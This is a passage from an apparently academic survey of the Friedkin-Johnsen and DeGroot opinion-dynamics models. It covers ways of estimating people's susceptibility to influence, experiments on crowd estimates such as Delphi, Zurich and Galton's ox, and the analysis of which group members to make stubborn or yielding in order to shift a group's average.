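A second revision can distinguish attachment to a first guess from slowness to change. Suppose the experimenter shows our person the same three guesses again, so the others' average stays at 1,250 lb. The table lists three kinds of people who all move to 1,160 lb in the first round.

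| Person | Susceptibility | Self-weight | After one revision (lb) | After two (lb) | Final (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 0.4 | 0 | 1,160 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Partly attached, partly slow | 0.7 | 0.43 | 1,160 | 1,178 | 1,186 |
| Slow | 1 | 0.6 | 1,160 | 1,196 | 1,250 |

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the fractions of the original distance that the person has covered after one and two revisions. The rule gives $f_1 = a_i(1-w_{ii})$ and $f_2 = f_1(1+a_iw_{ii})$, so

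$$a_i = f_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1} - 1$$

For the person in the middle row, the fractions are 0.40 and 0.52, which give an estimate of 0.7. An error of 10 lb in the second revision would change this estimate by about 0.17, so we again need many questions.

Even with unlimited questions, first and final opinions can't separate a person's susceptibility from their self-weight. Friedkin and Johnsen showed in 1990 that someone who listens to one immovable person ends up a fixed share of the way towards that person's opinion. When susceptibility varies between people, that share is $a_i(1-w_{ii})/(1-a_iw_{ii})$. It is 0.4 for a susceptibility of 0.4 with no self-weight, and also for a susceptibility of 0.5 with a self-weight of one-third. Both pairs give the same matrix $V$, so the ambiguity doesn't affect final opinions or social power, but it matters if the group stops early, because the two people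 approach the same final opinion at different speeds.

### Finding out who listens to whom

A person's susceptibility is also ambiguous if we don't know how much weight they gave to each of the other guesses. Suppose someone who guessed 1,100 lb sees guesses of 1,200 and 1,300 lb and moves to 1,150 lb. Their susceptibility is 0.5 if they listened only to the first person, 0.25 if they listened only to the second, and 0.33 if they listened to both equally.

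To estimate the weights and susceptibilities together, let $b_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ and rearrange the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

$$y_i(t+1)-y_i(0)=\sum_j b_{ij}\,\big[y_j(t)-y_i(0)\big]$$

Each revision on each question gives one equation for person $i$'s $n$ unknown values of $b_{ij}$. Once we have solved for these values, we can add them to get $a_i$, because the weights in a row of $W$ sum to 1. Dividing each $b_{ij}$ by $a_i$ then gives $w_{ij}$.

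*Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems* (2020) uses this separation to show what an eavesdropper could learn from a group's opinions. The method uses only the changes in opinion between rounds. The pull of the first guess is the same in every round, so it cancels. Each round's vector of changes is therefore $AW$ times the previous one.

The term for $j=i$ is zero in the first revision, so we cannot estimate $b_{ii}$ from data with only one revision per question, however many questions people answer. This is again the problem of telling attachment from slowness.

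The equations must also differ enough from one another. If two people always make the same guesses, we can't tell which of them a third person follows. If everybody starts in agreement, nobody moves, and any influence matrix fits, as *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) points out. In large groups, researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that most weights are zero, as *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) describes. An experimenter who decides who sees whose guesses doesn't need this assumption, because the weight on any guess a person can't see is zero.

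### Asking people instead of fitting

Friedkin and his colleagues avoid most of this estimation by asking people who influenced them. After a discussion, each person divides 100 chips among the members of the group, including themselves. Under the instructions in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2019), people who felt that the conversation had no influence on them keep all 100 chips, and people who abandoned their approach entirely keep none. Dividing each person's chip counts by 100 gives their row of $W$, and their susceptibility is set by the convention $a_i=1-w_{ii}$. The model then predicts everyone's final opinions from their initial ones, without being fitted to the outcome.

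In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen knew of no research programme that had tested their basic model's implications. They later ran their own experiments and reported them in publications including a 1999 paper, *Social Influence Networks and Opinion Change*, and a 2011 book. The book's chapter on testing, *Assessing the Model* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 2011), uses groups of two, three and four people. It compares predictions from people's reported weights with a baseline in which everyone converges to the average of the first opinions. This baseline is easy to beat, since any group that ends in disagreement contradicts it. Separately, the chapter fits susceptibilities to the data and checks them against the self-weights that people reported.

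In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) ran a longer experiment with 120 students in 30 groups of four. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas, such as how confident someone should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. Answers ran from 0 to 100. The 2019 study used problems about dividing a resource. The table gives the correlations between predicted and observed opinions, and the share of people whose final answers stayed within their group's initial range.

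| Task | People (groups) | Correlation, final opinions | Correlation, changes | Within initial range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 risky choices | 120 (30) | 0.87 | 0.81 | – |
| Diet for a voyage, within official limits | 80 (23) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Limits for a daily diet | 80 (23) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 85% |
| Ideal daily diet | 80 (23) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 92.5% |
| New posts for three university departments | 118 (34) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 89% |
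| State tax revenue | 118 (34) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 86% |

The correlations for changes are a harder test than those for final answers. In the voyage problem, the official limits already put carbohydrates well above protein and fat, so even a prediction that nobody would change their mind would correlate strongly with the final answers.

Between 7.5 and 15 percent of people ended with an opinion outside the range of their group's initial opinions, which the model cannot explain. The rest ended inside that range, which is consistent with any model in which people average opinions, whether or not they stay attached to their first guess. Neither study compares the Friedkin-Johnsen model with another model of influence.

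### How much the chips already contain

The researchers did not fit the weights to the final opinions, but the two aren't independent, because people hand out their chips after the discussion, when they know how far they have moved. Someone who hasn't changed their mind will keep all 100 chips, and the model will then correctly "predict" no change. Friedkin and colleagues say the 2019 study's two main limitations are that it relied on these reports and that it did not include groups outside the laboratory.

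A stricter test would use the chips from earlier discussions to predict the next discussion. The 15-dilemma experiment suits this test because the same people met repeatedly.

The model also fails in a way that the high correlations don't show. Of the 450 discussions in that experiment, 37 percent ended in disagreement, 32 percent in agreement on one member's first opinion, and 31 percent in agreement on a compromise. In the model, a group can agree exactly on a compromise that nobody started with only if every member is fully susceptible. But the students kept about 64 of their 100 chips on average, which implies that they were not fully susceptible. Under the convention $a_i=1-w_{ii}$, someone who keeps 64 chips should end up only 17 percent of the way from their first opinion to the average of the others' final opinions.

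A correlation can miss this because it measures whether predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the model predicted every change at half its real size, the correlation would still be perfect. Another result in the same study suggests that the model overstates people's attachment to their first opinions. When Friedkin and colleagues added first opinions to a regression that already contained the model's predictions, their coefficient was −0.28. If the model had given first opinions the right weight, the coefficient should have been near zero.

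### Stubbornness that changes from topic to topic

The 2016 experiment mainly tested whether people who sway one discussion become more stubborn in the next. In the theory, each person's self-weight equals their social power on the previous issue, or their average power over all earlier issues. Power should then gradually concentrate in one member of most groups.

As predicted, people with more past power had higher self-weights. By the last dilemma, a person whose average past power was 0.1 higher had a self-weight about 0.17 higher. Part of this may come from people who keep many chips every time, since a high self-weight also brings power. But students reported an average self-weight of 0.64, far above what the exact equation predicts. The powers in a group sum to 1, so self-weights in groups of four should average 0.25.

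An estimate of stubbornness from one topic may not hold for the next, even in the same group.

### Problems with a demonstrable answer

The risky choices and budgets had no right answer, so those experiments can't show whether influence made anyone more accurate. The 2019 study began with one problem that did have a right answer. Its 104 participants, in 30 groups, had to divide $10 million among three kinds of work on a device to get the best performance within set limits. Before the discussion, 35 percent had the wrong answer. After discussing it, 27 of the 30 groups agreed on an answer, and all 27 chose the right one.

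Averaging a right answer with wrong ones would normally give another wrong answer. To reproduce this result with the model, we have to treat the people with the right answer as immovable and everyone else as fully susceptible. We can set those values once we know who was right, but the model can't derive them from the guesses. People presumably yielded because others could show them the arithmetic. The most accurate people therefore yielded least, so influence corrected the group's average.

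Friedkin and Bullo studied this kind of problem in more detail in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (2017). Bullo gives an example in *On the Dynamics of Opinions and Influence Systems* (2018). Two medical teams are working independently on a cure. One must solve two problems, with chances of 0.60 and 0.45, and the other must solve three, with chances of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. If all the problems are independent, the first team succeeds with probability 0.27 and the second with probability 0.646, so the chance that at least one team finds a cure is $1-0.73\times0.354$, or about 0.74.

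Friedkin told UC Santa Barbara's news service that groups run a substantial risk of adopting false positions even when someone could explain how to get the right answer. The 2017 study concludes that the model "substantially clarifies" how truth wins, which is a weaker achievement than forecasting which groups will find it. Bullo adds that people learned over the sequence of problems. He presents the study as part of the same series as the risky-choice experiment, which took its weights from people's own reports.

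### Predicting answers in advance

To predict how someone will revise an estimate, we need to measure their susceptibility beforehand. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues did this with 861 people online, who estimated the proportions of colours in one game and the number of items in a picture in another. Each game had three rounds, with two chances to revise after seeing other people's answers. The researchers estimated susceptibilities from some games and used them to predict answers in others.

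They used a model related to the DeGroot model, in which people feel no lasting pull towards their first guess. In each revision, a person moves a fraction of the way from their current opinion to the group's average, and this fraction can differ between the two revisions. They compared the model with a prediction that nobody would change their answer.

Using the same typical pair of fractions for everyone reduced the prediction error by 31 percent in the colour game and 18 percent in the counting game. Estimating a separate pair for each person did worse than predicting no change unless the researchers had more than about five earlier games from that person. With only two or three earlier games, sorting people into two types and using each type's typical fractions worked better than estimating each person's own.

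No model could have predicted the answers perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues used a control experiment to estimate the smallest error any model could achieve, which was 5.4 for colours and 8.2 for counting. Predicting no change gave an error of 11.8 in both games. The typical pair of fractions removed somewhat more than half of the removable error.

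This is good evidence that averaging predicts new answers, but it doesn't test whether people stay attached to their first guesses. Someone with no self-weight who is attached to their first guess would have a second fraction of zero if the group's average stayed the same. Someone who adjusts slowly would have two equal fractions. Because the model has two adjustable fractions for two revisions, it can fit either pattern.

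*Countering Election Sway* (2025) repeats a claim by Friedkin and Bullo that theirs is the only model of opinion change with a sustained series of experiments on people. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues say they were the first to test such a model's predictive power on real data. Both claims can be true if prediction means forecasting answers that weren't used to fit the model. By that standard, the Friedkin-Johnsen experiments mainly describe discussions that have already happened.

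The model's best-known application to public opinion also explains events after they happened. *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2016) extends the model to beliefs that depend on one another, and uses it to explain why American support for invading Iraq rose and later collapsed. The researchers chose the weights and starting beliefs to illustrate the mechanism instead of estimating them from data on the public.

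To test directly for lasting attachment to initial estimates, researchers could estimate each person's susceptibility and weights on one set of questions, then use these values to predict the third and later revisions on new questions. Over those revisions, attachment and slowness to change lead to increasingly different answers.

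## What happens when people see each other's estimates

Since the 1950s, researchers have asked groups to estimate something, shown people each other's answers and asked again. Some report that this influence makes the group more accurate, and others that it harms the group. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things, and most of the rest comes from two ways a group's average can move.

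Most of these experiments allow only one or a few revisions, so we need the shift after one revision rather than the final shift. If $s_i$ is again the social average that person $i$ hears, each person moves by $a_i(s_i-y_i(0))$, and averaging these movements gives

$$\bar y(1)-\bar y(0) = \bar a\,\big(\bar s-\bar y(0)\big) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(a,\;s-y(0)\big)$$

where a bar means the average over the group. Call the first term the *feedback gap*. It is zero if what people hear matches, on average, what the group thinks. Call the covariance the *resistance effect*. If everyone hears the same number, it equals the covariance between stubbornness and first guesses, so the average moves towards the guesses of people who resist. In the ten-person group with one immovable member, the feedback gap is zero and the resistance effect is 6.5 lb, the first instalment of the eventual 34 lb shift.

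The true value does not appear in either term. Influence improves the group's average only if the sum of the two terms moves it toward the true value without overshooting too far.

### Holdouts and swingers

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to pool expert opinion without letting the loudest person dominate. People answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports tests on students, mostly from UCLA, in groups of 11 to 30. They answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and saw the group's median and quartiles between rounds.

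After this feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Thinking again does not explain the gain, because when people in two experiments answered a second time without feedback, the median improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16.

Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate than both the swingers' answers and the whole group's average. If the swingers move towards the group's average, the group's average moves towards the holdouts' average. When the holdouts' average is closer to the truth than the group's, any point between the two is also closer than where the group started, so the group's estimate improves.

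In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a holdout has a susceptibility of zero. Suppose holdouts make up a fraction $p$ of the group, the swingers share a susceptibility $a$, and everyone hears the plain average. The resistance effect is then $p(1-p)a$ times the gap between the holdouts' average and the swingers'. For example, suppose the ox weighs 1,197 lb. Holdouts make up 40 percent of the group and their estimates average 1,210 lb, while the swingers' estimates average 1,260 lb and their susceptibility is 0.5. One revision moves the group's average from 1,240 to 1,234 lb, and further rounds would take it to about 1,231, a small improvement like those in the experiments.

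The two-group account does not explain all of it. The number of questions on which the whole group beat its own holdouts rose from 94 before feedback to 125 after it. Dalkey noted that this cannot happen if the swingers' average only moves towards the group's average. It can happen if some swingers are more stubborn than others. Suppose the truth is 1,200 lb and the holdout guesses 1,220. One swinger guesses 1,180 and has a susceptibility of 0.1, and the other guesses 1,300 and moves all the way to the group's average. The group's average then falls from 1,233 to 1,213 lb, which is closer to the truth than the holdout's guess.

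Dalkey also found that, among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He called this the "pull of the true", and it was much weaker than the pull of the median. Nothing in the Friedkin-Johnsen model attracts people to the truth, but the model would produce the same pattern if people who knew less were also less stubborn.

It isn't clear how much the holdouts knew. Their answers were mostly near the median, and someone who already agrees with the group has little reason to change. Since the median is usually more accurate than most individual answers, people near it will look well informed even if they got there by luck.

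More rounds did not always help. In one experiment with four rounds, the answers were most accurate after the first feedback and then got worse. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can produce this pattern when the group's most accurate member gradually gains too much influence. But participants also exchanged written reasons for their answers, and Dalkey could not tell whether the reasons had caused the decline.

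### Less spread without a better average

Dalkey noticed that feedback reduced the spread of the answers more than it reduced the group's error, and concluded that the answers had converged too much. Four decades later, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) made this the main argument against social influence.

Their participants were the 144 Zurich students whose skewed guesses made the arithmetic mean such a poor estimate. The students were in twelve groups of 12 and answered six questions five times each. On two questions, they saw no one else's answers. On two others, they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's previous answers, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. They earned money for every answer within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer answers, so they had no financial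 reason to agree for the sake of agreeing.

Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error as the squared distance between the average logarithm of the guesses and the logarithm of the truth. They report that seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the guesses. The error also fell slightly, especially when people saw the mean, but the reduction was not significant. Mavrodiev and colleagues, and later Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020) in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds*, wrote that the error had increased, which contradicts the reported result.

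They also describe a "range reduction effect", in which the truth ends up near the edge of the group's answers or outside them. This can happen when people move toward the group's average, even if the average itself stays the same. Suppose a group's guesses run from 150 lb below its average to 150 lb above it, and the truth is 100 lb above it. If everyone moves halfway to the average, all the guesses end up within 75 lb of it, and their range no longer includes the truth. An outsider who used the range of answers to judge the uncertainty would be misled.

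The students also became more confident as their answers converged, although the group's average was no more accurate.

The first guesses were more spread out on the questions where people saw nothing from the others. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people made more cautious guesses when they expected others to see them. If so, even the initial estimates contained some social influence, which matters for measuring stubbornness.

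### Individual errors and the group's error

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) reached the opposite conclusion. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, with 92 to 96 people in each of three conditions. In one condition, people answered twice on their own. In the other two, groups of 8 to 10 saw a table of everyone's estimates and confidence, discussed each question online for 90 seconds and answered again. The two group conditions differed only in whether the researchers paid people for their own accuracy or their group's, which had no consistent effect.

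Second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions in both discussion conditions, and on none when people worked alone. For example, the median error in estimates of the height of the world's tallest building (2,723 feet) fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet in one discussion condition and from 2,093 to 948 feet in the other, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 feet without discussion. The researchers then reanalysed the Zurich data using absolute errors and more sensitive statistical tests, and found that influence had helped there too.

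These results conflict with the Zurich findings less than they seem to. Gürçay and colleagues write that discussion improved the aggregate estimates, but their main tests compare individual people's errors. By the diversity prediction theorem, individuals become more accurate on average whenever their estimates move closer together, unless the group's average gets worse by enough to offset the gain.

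Suppose a group's average is 20 lb off and the spread is 60 lb, so the typical individual error is 63 lb. If influence halves the spread but makes the average 30 lb off, the typical individual error falls to 42 lb. One researcher could correctly report that influence had harmed the crowd's estimate, and another that it had helped the people in the crowd. (The theorem applies to squared errors, but absolute errors usually behave similarly.)

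Gürçay and colleagues also found that the most accurate member of each group changed their answer less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions, and the least accurate member changed more on all 16. Some of this difference would appear even if everyone were equally susceptible, because the worst guesses are usually the furthest from the group's average. If two people both have a susceptibility of 0.3, the one who starts 200 lb from the average moves 60 lb and the one who starts 20 lb away moves 6 lb. To show that accurate people are more stubborn, we have to compare susceptibilities instead of movements.

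They proposed a model in which a person's second estimate is a weighted average of their first estimate and the group's median:

$$y_i(1) = \frac{c_i}{n}\,y_i(0) + \Big(1-\frac{c_i}{n}\Big)\,\mathrm{median}\big(y(0)\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of group members person $i$ expects to outperform. This is one round of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with the median in place of the average and confidence as the measure of stubbornness. Its estimates were more accurate than people's first estimates on 15 of the 16 questions. But this test compares the model's estimates with the truth, not with what people wrote. Moving towards the median usually reduces individual errors whatever the weights, so the result is not evidence that confidence measures stubbornness.

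Confidence may not be a good guide to accuracy either. In the Delphi experiments, the more self-confident members were no more accurate than the whole group, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65.

Unlike the Zurich students, people in the Pennsylvania groups could also explain their answers. Explanations might spread knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. The kinds of comments people made accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the groups' accuracy, and Dalkey found no benefit from exchanging written reasons.

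### Which mean people hear and which mean we score

The Zurich researchers showed people the arithmetic mean of the group's guesses but judged the group by its geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting back. The arithmetic mean is higher unless all the guesses are equal, so on a logarithmic scale the feedback is above the group's average and pulls its guesses upwards.

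Mavrodiev and colleagues built a model of this experiment. The group's arithmetic mean pulls each person's estimate with strength $\alpha$, their own first guess pulls it back with strength $\beta$, and a little random noise is added. Without the noise, people settle on the same estimates as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model with equal weights and a susceptibility of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Everyone has the same susceptibility, so the resistance effect is zero and the arithmetic mean does not change. The geometric mean rises towards the arithmetic mean as the guesses converge.

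Whether this rise helps depends on where the crowd starts relative to the truth. The logarithms of the simulated first guesses had a variance of 0.72. In a large crowd with that spread and a susceptibility of 0.5, the geometric mean rises by 32 percent. If the initial mean was right, influence makes it 32 percent too high. Influence reduces the error only if the truth was more than about 15 percent above the initial mean. Mavrodiev and colleagues therefore argue against asking whether influence is good or bad for crowds in general.

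The real first guesses show the same thing. For all six Zurich questions, Lorenz and colleagues found that the geometric mean was too low and the arithmetic mean too high. From these figures, we can calculate how far, on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean would have to move towards the arithmetic mean to reach the truth. If it moved more than twice that far, its error would be larger than it was at the start.

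| Question | True value | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Movement that reaches the truth | Movement that starts to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland | 184 | 132 | 2,644 | 11% | 22% |
| Length of Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 338 | 1,959 | 44% | 88% |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 8,178 | 26,773 | 18% | 35% |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 174 | 838 | 8% | 16% |
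| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 285 | 1,017 | 63% | never |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 6,039 | 135,051 | 14% | 28% |

If people moved about a third of the way, influence would help on the border and rape questions, make almost no difference on immigration and hurt on the other three. This mixture could easily produce no significant change overall. The calculation is rough because it pools all 144 students, while each student saw the mean of only 12 people. Most groups would not have included the few enormous guesses that inflate the pooled arithmetic mean.

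Mavrodiev and Schweitzer extended the model to people who see every individual guess and give less weight to those far from their own. In their simulations, influence usually moved the crowd further from the truth and rarely made it more accurate. This is weaker evidence against influence than it seems, because everyone in the model is equally attached to their first guess. That rules out the improvement that can occur when people with accurate guesses are more stubborn than the rest. The share of simulated crowds that benefit also depends on which starting guesses the researchers choose.

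### Central people and skewed guesses

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the pattern of connections in a group affects its accuracy. They compared networks in which everyone had the same number of connections with networks in which one person was connected to everybody. The groups without a central person became more accurate even as their members' estimates became more similar. Tian, Wang and Bullo contrast this improvement with the Zurich result. The groups with a central person were more likely to become less accurate.

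If everyone has the same number of mutual connections and divides their attention equally among them, the columns of $W$ sum to 1 and the feedback gap is zero. If people simply average, any improvement in such a network must come from the resistance effect. Becker, Brackbill and Centola compared the size of people's revisions with their initial errors and found that more accurate people revised less, which is consistent with the Delphi finding about holdouts.

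A central person creates a feedback gap. Suppose everyone in a large group listens only to one person, whose guess is 100 lb above the group's average. If the average susceptibility is 0.34 and susceptibility is unrelated to first guesses, a single revision raises the average by about 34 lb. In a large unbiased crowd with bell-shaped errors, following one person almost always leaves the average farther from the truth, because the plain average is already so accurate. With 787 such guesses, a randomly chosen person has only about a 2 percent chance of being closer to the truth than the average is.

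Skewed guesses can reverse this. That fits the conclusion of Almaatouq and colleagues (2022) that the effect of a centralized network depends on the first guesses. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* is an earlier version of their work. Suppose the logarithms of a large crowd's guesses follow a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the truth, so that the arithmetic mean of the guesses is too high. A random person has a 54 percent chance of being closer to the truth than that mean if the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1, and an 84 percent chance if it is 2.

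In these skewed crowds, following a random central person would usually give a better estimate than the arithmetic mean. But it would occasionally produce a very large error, because that person might have the most extreme guess, so the expected squared error is higher than with the mean. Researchers who count how often a group improves can therefore disagree with researchers who average the size of the errors, even if they use the same data. Anyone who can collect all the guesses would do better to take the median than to trust one person.

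### Five responses to other people's estimates

In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017) had people in France and Japan answer questions one after another. Each person made an estimate, saw the geometric mean of the previous one or three final answers, and then revised. To control the information people saw, the researchers secretly added artificial participants who always gave the right answer and made up 0, 20, 43 or 80 percent of each sequence. The French experiment produced 5,394 pairs of first and revised estimates on 29 questions.

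The researchers calculated each person's "sensitivity", which is the susceptibility ratio from the previous section applied to logarithms. Its median was 0.34, so people typically moved about a third of the way towards what they saw. They identified five kinds of response:

| Response | Sensitivity | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict | below 0 | moves away from the other estimates |
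| Keep | 0 | repeats the first estimate |
| Compromise | between 0 and 1 | moves part of the way |
| Adopt | 1 | copies what they saw |
| Overreact | above 1 | moves past what they saw |

Many earlier researchers had treated contradiction and overreaction as noise, but Jayles and colleagues found them too common to ignore, especially overreaction.

People were fairly consistent in how stubborn they were. The researchers used the first 24 questions to identify the quarter of people who stayed closest to their own estimates and the quarter who stayed closest to other people's. On the last five questions, the first group were about seven times as likely to keep their estimate as to copy what they saw, while the second group were less than twice as likely. This supports treating stubbornness as a trait that lasts at least through one session of similar questions.

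People who kept their estimates after seeing other people's had been the most accurate to begin with, and people who adopted others' estimates or overreacted to them had been the least accurate. Yet without artificial experts, the group's median did not improve significantly. Stubborn people can be the most accurate without shifting the group's average, because the resistance effect depends on whether their guesses are above or below that average. Suppose equal numbers of people guess 1,080, 1,180 and 1,280 lb, and the ox weighs 1,200 lb. The middle third are the most accurate. If they have a stubbornness of 0.9 and everyone else has 0.5, the high and low guessers move inwards equally and the group's average stays at 1,180 lb.

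Stubbornness became a disadvantage when the other estimates were accurate. Once artificial experts made up 43 percent of the sequence, the people who adopted others' estimates or overreacted to them ended up the most accurate. At 80 percent, people who kept their own estimates still gained nothing from the experts' correct answers. Those who adopted the estimates they saw were almost exactly right.

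Jayles and colleagues then fitted a model to these data and used it to study what would happen if the artificial participants gave wrong answers. It predicts that slightly exaggerated answers would help the group more than correct ones, because people tend to underestimate large quantities. For example, if people guess 100 lb too low on average and move 34 percent of the way towards what they see, seeing the truth would leave them 66 lb too low, while seeing a figure 100 lb too high would leave them only 32 lb too low. The researchers did not test this on people, and it would work only for someone who already knew the direction and rough size of the bias.

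People also moved a larger fraction of the distance toward what they saw when their own estimates were further from it, up to a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 300). Dalkey had similarly found that people's chance of changing their answer rose almost in proportion to its distance from the median, until that distance was quite large. Some earlier research found the opposite for questions that people knew more about.

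If susceptibility depends on distance from the average, a lopsided group's average will shift even if nobody is stubborn by nature. Suppose nine people guess 1,000 lb and one guesses 2,000 lb, so the average is 1,100 lb. The nine are close to the average and have a susceptibility of 0.2, while the tenth is far from it and has a susceptibility of 0.6. One revision lowers the average to 1,064 lb. This improves the estimate if the true weight is near 1,000 lb, but worsens it if the true weight is 1,600 lb or more, because the average has moved away from the most accurate guess.

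### What the two models can reproduce

The next table compares the experimental findings with what each model can produce.

| Finding | Friedkin-Johnsen | DeGroot |
|---|---|---|
| Spread shrinks while the average barely moves | yes | yes |
| The average moves towards accurate holdouts | yes, if stubbornness goes with accuracy | yes, if self-weight goes with accuracy |
| A central person moves the average | yes | yes |
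| The geometric mean rises when people hear the arithmetic mean | yes | yes |
| People move a larger fraction of the way when they are further off | no | no |
| People contradict or overreact | no | no |
| First guesses share a bias | no, the model takes first guesses as given | no, for the same reason |

The DeGroot model does as well as the Friedkin-Johnsen model in every row, because none of these findings depends on a lasting attachment to the first guess. The Pennsylvania and French experiments allowed only one revision, and the two models can produce identical estimates after a single revision. The Zurich students revised four times, so their estimates could in principle distinguish lasting attachment from slow revision. Mavrodiev and colleagues reproduce the main Zurich results with a model that includes attachment, but they do not test whether a model without it would fit equally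 well.

Neither model explains the bias people had before they saw anyone else's estimate, and averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. In Zurich, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low on every question, by 12 to 55 percent. In the Delphi experiments, the first medians were also further from the truth than they would have been if people's errors had been independent and centred on the truth.

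People who share a bias can still agree closely, so agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Cooke finds in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs. In the Delphi data, the correlation between the spread of the first answers and the group's error was only 0.26. After feedback, the group's error was larger for a given amount of spread, because some of the agreement now came from people copying each other.

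## Choosing which people to make stubborn or yielding

The experiments so far did not control how stubborn people were. Ristache and colleagues ask how much better or worse a crowd's estimate could become if someone did. For example, an organiser at Galton's cattle show might pick $k$ visitors and make each of them either immovable or fully susceptible. The researchers call the chosen people "stooges", after the actors in the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments.

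### Asch's actors

Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a line on another card. Each real participant sat among actors, who in some rounds all gave the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the error rates from his 1951 report. The 37 people in a control group, who wrote their answers privately, were wrong less than 0.7 percent of the time. Participants were wrong 2.8 percent of the time when facing one actor and 12.8 percent when facing two, and three actors were enough for the full effect.

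*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 210 people and five actors per group. Participants gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent when the researchers offered money for correct ones. Of the personality traits examined, only openness convincingly predicted who would conform, so an organiser could not easily tell in advance who was already stubborn.

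The stooges of Ristache and colleagues start from their own honest guesses, unlike Asch's actors, who lied. The organiser changes only how firmly the stooges hold those guesses. Some become fully susceptible to other people's opinions, whereas Asch's actors stuck to their answers.

If everyone gives equal weight to every opinion, it is easy to choose whose stubbornness to change in order to shift the average. Suppose all 787 people in Galton's crowd have a stubbornness of 0.5, and their guesses are normally distributed around the true weight with the real standard deviation of 61.9 lb. To push the average up, the organiser can make the 25 highest guessers immovable and the 25 lowest fully susceptible. This raises the final average by about 9 lb, close to the most that changing any 50 people's stubbornness could achieve. In an uneven network, the choice also depends on who listens to whom.

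### Why extreme settings are enough to move the average

*Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* introduced the idea of changing people's susceptibility, instead of their opinions, to make the sum of final opinions as high or as low as possible. The best susceptibility for each person is always at one end of the allowed range.

The random walk that traces an opinion back to a first guess shows why. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a walk, having moved on from person $i$, returns to $i$ before it stops. Let $q_i$ be the average first guess it records if it never returns. Then

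$$y_i(\infty) = \lambda_i\,y_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\,q_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1-a_i}{1-a_i p_i}$$

Neither $p_i$ nor $q_i$ depends on person $i$'s own susceptibility. As $a_i$ rises from 0 to 1, $\lambda_i$ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the person's final opinion moves in one direction, from their first guess to $q_i$. Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*, prove that in a connected network everyone else's final opinion moves in the same direction. The group's average is therefore highest when $a_i$ is at one end of its range and lowest when it is at the other.

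In the earlier three-person example, person 2 guesses 1,200 lb and has $q_2 = 1{,}300$ lb. Making this person immovable gives a group average of 1,250 lb, and making them fully susceptible gives 1,300 lb. Intermediate levels of susceptibility give averages between these two values.

In 2018, Abebe and colleagues also claimed that, after a change of variables, the sum is a convex function of people's settings, which would have made it easy to minimize. They later withdrew the claim, but showed that changing one person's setting at a time still finds the best settings when there is no limit on how many people can change.

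An extreme setting isn't always best for other goals. Suppose Ann listens only to Ben, and Ben listens only to Carol. Ann first guesses 1,200 lb and is fully susceptible, Ben first guesses 1,100 lb, and Carol never moves from 1,300 lb. The organiser wants to keep final opinions close to the average first guess, 1,200 lb. If Ben's susceptibility is 0.5, he and Ann settle at exactly 1,200 lb. If he is immovable, they end at 1,100 lb, and if he is fully susceptible, they end at 1,300 lb. Ristache and colleagues acknowledge that extremes may not be optimal for their goals, but use them because they make the stooge's role clear.

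### Why the best stooges are hard to find

A network of 3,409 people contains about $10^{112}$ different groups of 50, far too many to check. This problem probably has no shortcut, though some others of its size do.

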